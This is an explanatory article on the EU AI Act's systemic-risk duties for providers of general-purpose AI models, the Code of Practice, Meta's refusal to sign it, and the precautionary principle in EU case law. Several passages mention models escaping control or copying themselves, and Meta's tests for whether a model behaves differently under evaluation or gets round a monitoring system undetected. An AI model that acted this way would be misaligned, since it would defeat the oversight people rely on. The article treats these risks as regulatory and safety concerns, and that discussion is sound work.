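# Do the EU's systemic-risk duties for general-purpose AI regulate speculative harms?

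## What must providers of the most capable AI models do under the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last of which falls in August 2028, according to the *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* from the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and it sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, on which other companies build such products, and places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. These developers must look for and reduce "systemic risks" in their models, a term that includes harms that have not yet happened. Some companies and governments regard this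 as regulation based on conjecture, while some safety researchers and civil-society groups think the duties are too weak or aimed at the wrong harms.

### The models and their providers

Under *Article 3* of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. A typical example is a large language model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

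Article 3 gives no number for "significant generality", so the Commission set a working test in guidelines, which do not bind the courts. According to the European Commission's online guide, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model meets this test if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total roughly measures the computing used to train the model.

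The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

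### The definition of systemic risk

Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The Act gives no formula for combining the two. Under this definition, a remote chance of mass casualties and a high chance of minor losses are both risks, and an assessor has to estimate both probability and severity to determine how large either risk is.

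Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which is easier to take in pieces.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. On a plain reading, the definition excludes a danger that any small, old model poses to the same degree.

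A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use them, or from harmful effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". These can be effects on society as a whole, or on fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health. The words "reasonably foreseeable" extend the definition beyond harm that has already occurred to harm that has not happened but that a provider must still consider. Article 3 does not define the phrase separately. Its closest entry defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of AI systems, but that definition repeats the words "reasonably foreseeable".

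Finally, the effects must be ones that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". This chain runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build products on it, to the people who use those products. A flaw in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products at once.

*Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law; they impose no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital also lists concerns from "international approaches" to AI: weapons development, offensive hacking, models that escape human control or copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, loss of privacy, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting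 up to an entire city. In its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission summarises systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact.

### How a model enters the category

The systemic-risk duties apply only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

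Judging capability model by model is slow, so Article 51 adds a presumption. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would need about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips working together would need less than twelve days. The reasoning behind the scheme, set out in Recital 111, is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities and that computation is an approximate measure of capability. There is dispute over how good a measure it is, and the European Commission describes the threshold as under review.

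Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Since companies plan training runs in advance, the deadline can fall well before the model is finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

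The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs criteria from an annex to the Act: the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and private users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it can use. The Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A provider can request a reassessment of its model's designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

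### The four duties

Once a model is in the class, *Article 55* adds four duties to the baseline ones. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and document the adversarial tests;
- assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level", along with their sources, whether they arise from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it;
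- keep track of serious incidents, and report them and possible remedies without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it depends on, with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Providers must assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, so they cannot wait until a risk has materialized. But Article 55 does not name specific dangers or set a level at which a risk is low enough. The term "serious incident" is more concrete. Its definition in Article 3(49), which was written for AI systems, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

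Article 55 also lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply until the EU has a harmonised standard, an official technical standard written to support the law. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

### One model's path through the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, and it expands the brief text of Article 55 into ten commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs of the working groups for this chapter, which is credited to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories are not automatically presumed to comply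 with the Act.

Suppose a company is training a language model called Larch, which it hopes to release in September. In March its engineers see that the training run will pass 10^25 operations, and the company notifies the Commission within two weeks.

The company must next write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risk. Its management must approve the Framework within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release. The company sets out its risk acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. It also describes the safeguards each level of risk would require, estimates when it will build a model that reaches a higher level, and states who in the company is responsible for what. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. Meanwhile, the engineers run quick,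 often automated tests on Larch at points fixed in advance, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computation.

Before release, the company must carry out one full round of assessment, which begins with identifying risks. Part of this is an open search, in which the company lists risks under five headings taken from Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and the concentration of power. The company then examines which of the listed risks are systemic for Larch. Where data are poor, signatories accept the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before its existence and extent are fully proved, and they agree to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption.

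Whatever the open search turns up, every signatory must also assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or more destructive, for instance by lowering the skill that a malicious person needs.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
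- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company writes scenarios for each risk. One for cyber offence might describe a criminal group with modest skills that uses Larch to find a flaw in software that many hospitals share and to write the attack code, then shuts down admissions in several countries.

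The company then analyses how plausible and how damaging such a scenario is. It collects information that does not depend on Larch, such as incident records, forecasts and interviews with experts. It also tests the model itself, and the tests must include some open-ended probing for unpredicted behaviour. The Code mentions uplift studies as one method, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model. The company uses this material to map the steps by which the harm could happen and to estimate its probability and severity, the two components of risk in Article 3(2). The estimate need not be a number. Samwald and colleagues accept a label such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution.

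The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must have defined measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that Larch has not reached. Suppose a model reaches the second cyber tier if it can break into a defended company network without expert help, and Larch does this in testing with its safeguards off. The company's own criteria allow it to release such a model only behind safeguards that withstand determined attempts to get round them, but its testers get round Larch's in an afternoon. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It concludes that the risk is not acceptable, so it may not proceed.

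The company must now mitigate the risk. It could train Larch to refuse more requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or release it to vetted users first. It must also secure the model, because a thief who copies its parameters (the numbers that training produces) can strip out the safeguards. The company must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups unconnected to any state. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. After making these changes, the company repeats the identification, analysis and decision steps. Suppose Larch passes this time.

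The company records the results in a Model Report, where it also explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It describes its tests and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can form its own view. The AI Office should have the report by the time Larch goes on the market. The AI Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends an interim report with the core justification without delay. The company does not need a licence or the AI Office's approval to release the model.

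After release in September the company watches how people use Larch and gives independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. As long as Larch is among its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace it. If something goes badly wrong, the time for a first report runs from the moment the company learns that Larch was involved:

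| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company may treat a later, weaker model as "similarly safe or safer" if it foresees no materially different scenario for that model, the model scores no higher than Larch on the relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests that it is more dangerous. The company may then skip some of the work, such as arranging that access for outside evaluators.

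### Dates and fines

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 delayed the provision on fines until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's other enforcement powers over these models also began. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the meantime, according to the Commission's online note on its enforcement powers, most of the relevant providers signed the Code and began to carry it out.

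In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which simplified parts of it and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation did not change the systemic-risk duties or their dates.

Under *Article 101* the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaching the duties themselves, ignoring a request for documents, supplying misleading information, and refusing the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. When setting the fine, the Commission must take account of any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. It must also give the provider its preliminary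 findings and a hearing before it decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

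## What did Meta and the other objectors argue?

Opposition to the Code and the duties behind it peaked in the month before those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Meta refused to sign, a group of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, trade associations complained of the burden, and the US government accused the Commission of coercion. Together they raised four objections: that the harms are unproven, that the rules are unclear, that the Code demands more than the Act, and that compliance costs Europe too much. People often treat these as one protest against speculative harms, but they need different answers. Better evidence about AI cyberattacks, for example, would not satisfy a company that finds the Code badly drafted.

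### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on Friday 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta had already accused the Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose models. In his statement, reproduced at length in TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, Kaplan said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code creates "a number of legal uncertainties" for developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that 44 of Europe's largest businesses had asked the Commission for a pause, and that Meta shared their concerns. He argued that the over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in Europe and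 stunt European companies that want to build on it.

Kaplan never uses the word "speculative" or a synonym for it to describe the harms, and he mentions no harm, risk or catastrophe of any kind. He does make the other three objections.

Kaplan also doesn't say which provisions he finds unclear or which measures he finds excessive. His complaint could be about any of the Code's chapters, which cover copyright, transparency and safety. Citing the refusal as a protest against regulating hypothetical catastrophes goes beyond what he wrote.

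### Who does call the harms speculative?

The objection about evidence comes mostly from scientists. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Kaplan wrote, had told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." LeCun has argued that language models lack lasting memory, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that nobody should worry about controlling superhuman machines before someone has an idea how to build one smarter than a house cat. His argument depends on what models can do, and they can do far more now than in 2024. It also concerns loss of control rather than misuse, and a criminal can use a model to write attack code even if it lacks the abilities LeCun describes.

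Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. When astronomers give an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, they argue, the uncertainty comes from measurement errors within a well-understood theory, and more observations will reduce it. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems might escape control, so a probability for that event mostly reflects ignorance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid drastic measures based on such numbers and work to reduce the uncertainty, for example by monitoring how AI systems fail. Article 55's requirements for incident reporting and documented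 testing fit that advice fairly well, so one can accept their view of the evidence and still support a good part of the duties.

President Trump has put the objection more bluntly, dismissing existential risk from AI as a "hoax". But Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that his administration's complaint about the Code itself accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which leaves open whether the risks are real. Vice President JD Vance made the economic case in Paris in February 2025, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

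The administration's later conduct also makes it hard to call it a consistent sceptic. In June 2026 the White House pressed Meta to join a voluntary programme under which OpenAI, Google and others submit their latest models for government review of their abilities and vulnerabilities, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Someone can consistently think that extinction is a fantasy and still want to know whether a new model can break into a power company, but the second concern is one of the four specified risks in the Code.

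Meta itself has come closest to making this objection in the first version of its safety framework. Meta (2025) said it would concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The passage explains the framework's scope and is not about EU law. Meta published it in February 2025, five months before the refusal. By urgent catastrophes it meant cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which the Code also covers.

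### The call for a pause

The letter that Kaplan cited came from European companies in early July 2025. He listed Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and the bank BNP among those behind it. The executives asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, and complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" EU regulation. They objected on grounds of clarity and competitiveness, and did not dispute that advanced models could cause large-scale harm.

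Most of these companies do not train models anywhere near the compute threshold. Airbus and BNP buy models or build products on them, and the stricter rules for high-risk systems affect both companies much more directly than Article 55 does. Mistral, the French developer, is an exception. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral was among the companies that asked for the two-year delay and that the Commission declined, but Mistral still signed the Code.

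Trade associations made similar objections. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies including Meta and Google, said when the Code appeared that it placed a disproportionate burden on providers. This repeats the objection about cost, but it also raises a legal issue because proportionality is a general principle of EU law.

The complaint about uncertainty is hard to reconcile with the choice not to sign. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), companies that decline the Code forgo the legal certainty that signatories receive. Bertuzzi adds that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate without an agreed text to cite. Kaplan could answer that signatories face uncertainty too, because they know which document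 will be used to judge them but may not know what it requires. Whether the duties are that vague depends on their wording, and Kaplan's statement contains no example of a vague duty.

### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

This claim is easier to test, because anyone can set the Code's measures beside Article 55. The results differ from measure to measure.

Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines of between two and fifteen days. These deadlines make the Act's duty more precise without adding a new one, since an authority enforcing the Act would eventually have to decide how many days are too many. Even so, a company may find two days too short after a power grid is disrupted, when its engineers are still working out what happened.

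External evaluation is a better example for Kaplan. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and carry out adversarial testing, but it does not specify who must do the testing. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, which suggests that the legislators considered outside testers and left the choice open. The Code largely removes that choice. Before release, a signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Defenders of the Code can reply that outside testing has become part of the state of the art, and that a law on systemic risk should prevent companies from relying only on their own assessments. The second point is a good argument for the policy,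 but it does not show that Article 55 already required outside testing.

The Code departs furthest from the text of Article 55 in its rules on company organisation. Commitment 8, the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. Signatories must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a "healthy risk culture". Article 55 has no equivalent requirements. A company can hardly assess and mitigate risks if nobody is in charge of doing so, and the report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, but a duty to have a healthy culture is quite different from a duty to test a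 model. The report also acknowledges that the allocation of responsibilities is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. It appeared in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, which lends some support to the complaint about unclear rules.

Kaplan is partly right about the detail, but "far beyond the scope" is too strong. Article 56 of the Act expressly directs the drafters of codes to cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, so a code that merely repeated Article 55 would not have met that requirement. The Code is also voluntary. Its chairs describe the safety chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with part of the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A company that thinks outside evaluators are unnecessary can decline to sign and argue the point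 with the AI Office.

How free companies are not to sign the Code depends on how the AI Office treats those that don't. If it measures everyone against the Code, the extra measures bind non-signatories too, in practice if not in law. There is a hint of this in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, where Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes that the AI Office now expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires compliance with its own articles, and following the Code's chapters is only one way to achieve that. Mätzler's phrasing may be loose, but if the AI Office does think in these terms, Kaplan's objection is much stronger than it was in 2025.

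### Meta's own framework

Meta was already managing catastrophic risk under its own rules when it refused to sign the Code. The first version of its framework implemented the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Meta had signed in May 2024. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of the listed attack scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk.

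Meta included a danger only if it met four conditions. The harm had to have a plausible causal path, with a scenario that testers could simulate. It had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. And its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. None of the conditions required that the harm had ever happened. Meta said that the outcomes it listed did not reflect its models' current capabilities, yet it was prepared to halt a project over them. That is close to the Act's requirement on "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

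Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the first version in April 2026, extends this to loss of control, the risk that sceptics most often call speculative. Set against the Code's list, the two versions look like this:

| Risk that every signatory must assess | Meta, February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered | Covered |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not covered | Under study, no set tests |
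| Cyber offence | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta takes the problem of speculation seriously in its approach to loss of control. It accepts that many of the possible harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable", so it does not try to list them. It looks at whether two particular means of control would fail: its staff's ability to judge a model's safety before release, and their ability to monitor it in operation. Meta first checks, among other things, whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, and whether it can behave differently when it is under evaluation. A model that passes one of these checkpoints goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer or getting round a monitoring system without detection. In a footnote,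 Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people lost control of a powerful system, which is at least as precautionary as anything in the Code.

Meta leaves nuclear weapons out of the table because scarce materials limit attackers more than a lack of expert knowledge does. It gives no reason for leaving out manipulation, but its four conditions may explain the omission, since a slow distortion of public opinion is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes. If Meta signed the Code, it would have to write scenarios and measurable tiers for manipulation and for nuclear and radiological weapons.

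The new version makes the "high" tier easier to reach but softens the consequences of reaching a tier. A model now qualifies as "high" if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old standard was uniquely enabling one. "Stop" and "do not release" have become "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". Under both versions, Meta decides for itself whether the mitigations are good enough. The Code also leaves that decision to the company, but the AI Office receives the reasoning behind it.

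Meta's framework includes some of the measures that Article 55 does not mention. A Chief AI Officer oversees risk management, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries it out. An internal governance team reviews their work, and the board supervises all of it. The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director has enough "human, financial, and computational resources", a list close to the one in Commitment 8. But Meta brings in outside experts only "where appropriate", so external evaluation remains a real difference.

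Meta's framework plans for three of these catastrophes, so the company's objection to the Code cannot rest on a belief that they are too fanciful to plan for. But the framework doesn't prove that Meta has come round to the EU's view. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It applies above 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and the same figure Meta uses to define a frontier model, so it may well account for much of the new version.

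Meta has also put the plans into practice. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it describes testing its model Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards, and reports that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta gives the result for all three areas and judges the remaining risks acceptable.

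### Costs and late launches

Kaplan gives no figure, example or mechanism to support his prediction that the Code will throttle AI in Europe. Evidence on what the duties cost providers and whether they delay model releases in Europe would help to assess it.

EU officials disagree with Kaplan about cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports their view that signing the Code may save money, because companies that find their own way to comply may face higher administrative costs. This compares two ways of obeying the law, but does not tell us what the law itself costs. For a company like Meta, the added expense depends on what it would have done anyway. Meta already runs adversarial tests, writes safety reports and pays people to manage risk. The new requirements are using outside evaluators, covering extra risk categories and keeping the AI Office informed. These would be a greater burden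 for a small developer that had just crossed the compute threshold than for Meta, which took in $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026). If it took in that much for four quarters, the maximum fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models would be nearly $7 billion, so a breach could cost Meta far more than complying.

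The best-known delays to AI launches in Europe happened before the systemic-risk duties applied and had other causes. In June 2024 Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection authority objected to its plans for training on users' posts, and the assistant did not arrive until March 2025. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold a model that handles images as well as text from the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its difficulty then was with data protection law. Apple held back its AI features that summer because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. These cases show that EU rules can delay a product, which makes Kaplan's prediction plausible, but they can't show that Article 55 or the Code has done so. That would require evidence that models released since August 2025 came out later in Europe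 than in the United States for a reason connected to systemic risk.

Google's position suggests that the worry about competitiveness is sincere but not decisive. Google signed the Code in July 2025 even as it warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development and use of AI.

### Who signed, and where Meta stands now

The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller companies with no model in the systemic-risk class. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list.

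Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In its announcement, which appears in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said it "supports AI safety" but attacked other parts of the rules as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions over-reach. Because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements in those areas. xAI signed the one chapter that one would expect a reluctant company to skip if the speculative nature of the harms were driving companies away.

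In July 2026 Meta signed a separate voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which supports Article 50 of the Act, but it continues to reject the general-purpose Code. PPC Land points out that these positions don't contradict each other, because the two codes deal with different duties. Meta could still sign the general-purpose Code, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

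Meta's habit of publishing its models does not exempt it either, because the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In September 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far, and had not decided whether to publish its parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the model is in the systemic-risk class, Article 55 applies whether or not Meta publishes them.

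### What the campaign for delay achieved

The Commission refused the two-year pause in July 2025 but proposed changes to the Act itself before the end of the year. Negotiations on the changes collapsed in early May 2026, but a provisional agreement followed on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

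The chief executives got much of what they wanted for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the delay at 16 months for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI built into regulated products. It also reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, and the systemic-risk duties had been in force for almost a year. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), published in the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, likewise reports that the amendment did not change the enforcement start date of 2 August 2026, so the delay helped the large AI developers' customers but not the developers themselves.

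The amendment brought Meta more supervision. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Meta's assistant runs on Meta's own models, so the rule appears to cover it. Mätzler reports that on 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

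## When does EU law treat a harm as too speculative to regulate?

People who call a harm speculative can mean four different things:

- The harm has never happened. In recorded history, for example, no asteroid has destroyed a city.
- Nobody has shown a causal path to it. Parents may fear that a new food dye causes asthma although no study connects the two.
- Nobody can estimate its probability. Engineers may know exactly how saboteurs could breach a dam and have no idea how likely anyone is to try.
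- Experts disagree about it, whether over the causal path, the probability or the severity.

A harm can be speculative in one of these senses and well supported in the others. No asteroid has ever destroyed a city, but astronomers can explain how one would and calculate the odds that a particular asteroid will. Sceptics about AI risk also differ in which sense they emphasise. LeCun doubts that any causal path leads from language models to machines that escape control, while Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid comparison is about probability. Meta's framework requires a plausible causal path for every catastrophe it covers, but does not require a precedent.

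The EU courts' own term is a "purely hypothetical" risk, and the leading case on it concerns animal feed.

### Pfizer's antibiotic

For decades farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed because the animals grew faster on less food. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use against some human infections. Scientists feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that the human drugs would stop working.

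Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces the dispute to Denmark, which banned the additive based on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat to public health, since Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, but warned that they might need them later. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which concluded in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee added that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures for how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Denmark then produced a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the study contained nothing new.

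In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin in feed anyway, along with three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban, arguing that the EU was pursuing "zero risk" and had put politics before science. The court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, because economic interests could not outweigh public health (Court of First Instance, 1999). Pfizer lost the main case on 11 September 2002.

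Under the Court's rule, the EU institutions do not have to wait for a harm to occur or prove conclusively that the risk is real or how serious it would be. But they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. The precautionary principle applies when the data available at the time support the existence of a risk but do not fully demonstrate it.

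To show that a risk falls in that territory, the institutions must first obtain a scientific assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the circumstances allow. They then make a political decision about how much risk society should accept, based partly on how severe and reversible the harm would be. They can reject the experts' advice, but Segnana notes that they must then give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard. Judges intervene only if the institutions have made a manifest error or misused their powers. Segnana approves of this division of labour because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should run.

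The Council passed the test because it could cite three scientific studies linking the additive to resistance in humans, and because resistance, once it spreads, is almost impossible to reverse. Yet the harm Denmark feared was speculative in all four senses. Danish patients had not suffered it. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), nobody had proved the link between the additives and resistance in people. The scientific committee said there were no figures to quantify the risk, and it disagreed with the Danish laboratory and with the World Health Organisation, which wanted the practice to end. Pfizer still lost the case. A risk counts as purely hypothetical only in a stronger version of the second sense, where the causal path lacks scientific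 support as well as proof.

Precaution was relatively easy to justify in Pfizer's case, though, because scientists had been warning about resistance since the 1970s and understood the general mechanism. The judgment gives much less guidance on a risk whose mechanism is in dispute.

In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided on the same day, the Court upheld the ban on a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, although the scientific committee had never given an opinion on it. Times Higher Education reports that the judges let the institutions reason from what was known about related antibiotics. By analogy, evidence about one AI model could justify precautions for another, provided that their abilities really are similar. A year later the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, adopted the rule against purely hypothetical risks in a case about Italy's suspension of foods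 made from genetically modified maize. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* is about that case.

### The Commission's guidelines and a case it lost

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes how the Commission meant to use precaution, and the Court later largely endorsed this approach in Pfizer. The communication is guidance and does not change the law. Under it, an authority may invoke the principle once a preliminary scientific evaluation shows "reasonable grounds for concern" about dangerous effects.

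The communication also addresses three of the four meanings of "speculative". It says authorities should not treat missing proof of cause and effect, or a missing numerical probability, as a reason to do nothing. When experts disagree, the European Commission wants authorities to consider even a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable. Another policy brief, *The Precautionary Principle* (2019), says regulation can be legitimate even when the evidence is "incomplete or speculative".

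An authority that relies on the precautionary principle must keep its measures proportionate to the level of protection it has chosen, consistent with how it treats similar risks, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It must also review them as the science develops. These conditions were written for dangers to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. That easily covers a model that helps someone make a pathogen, but a court would have to extend the principle to cover one that distorts an election.

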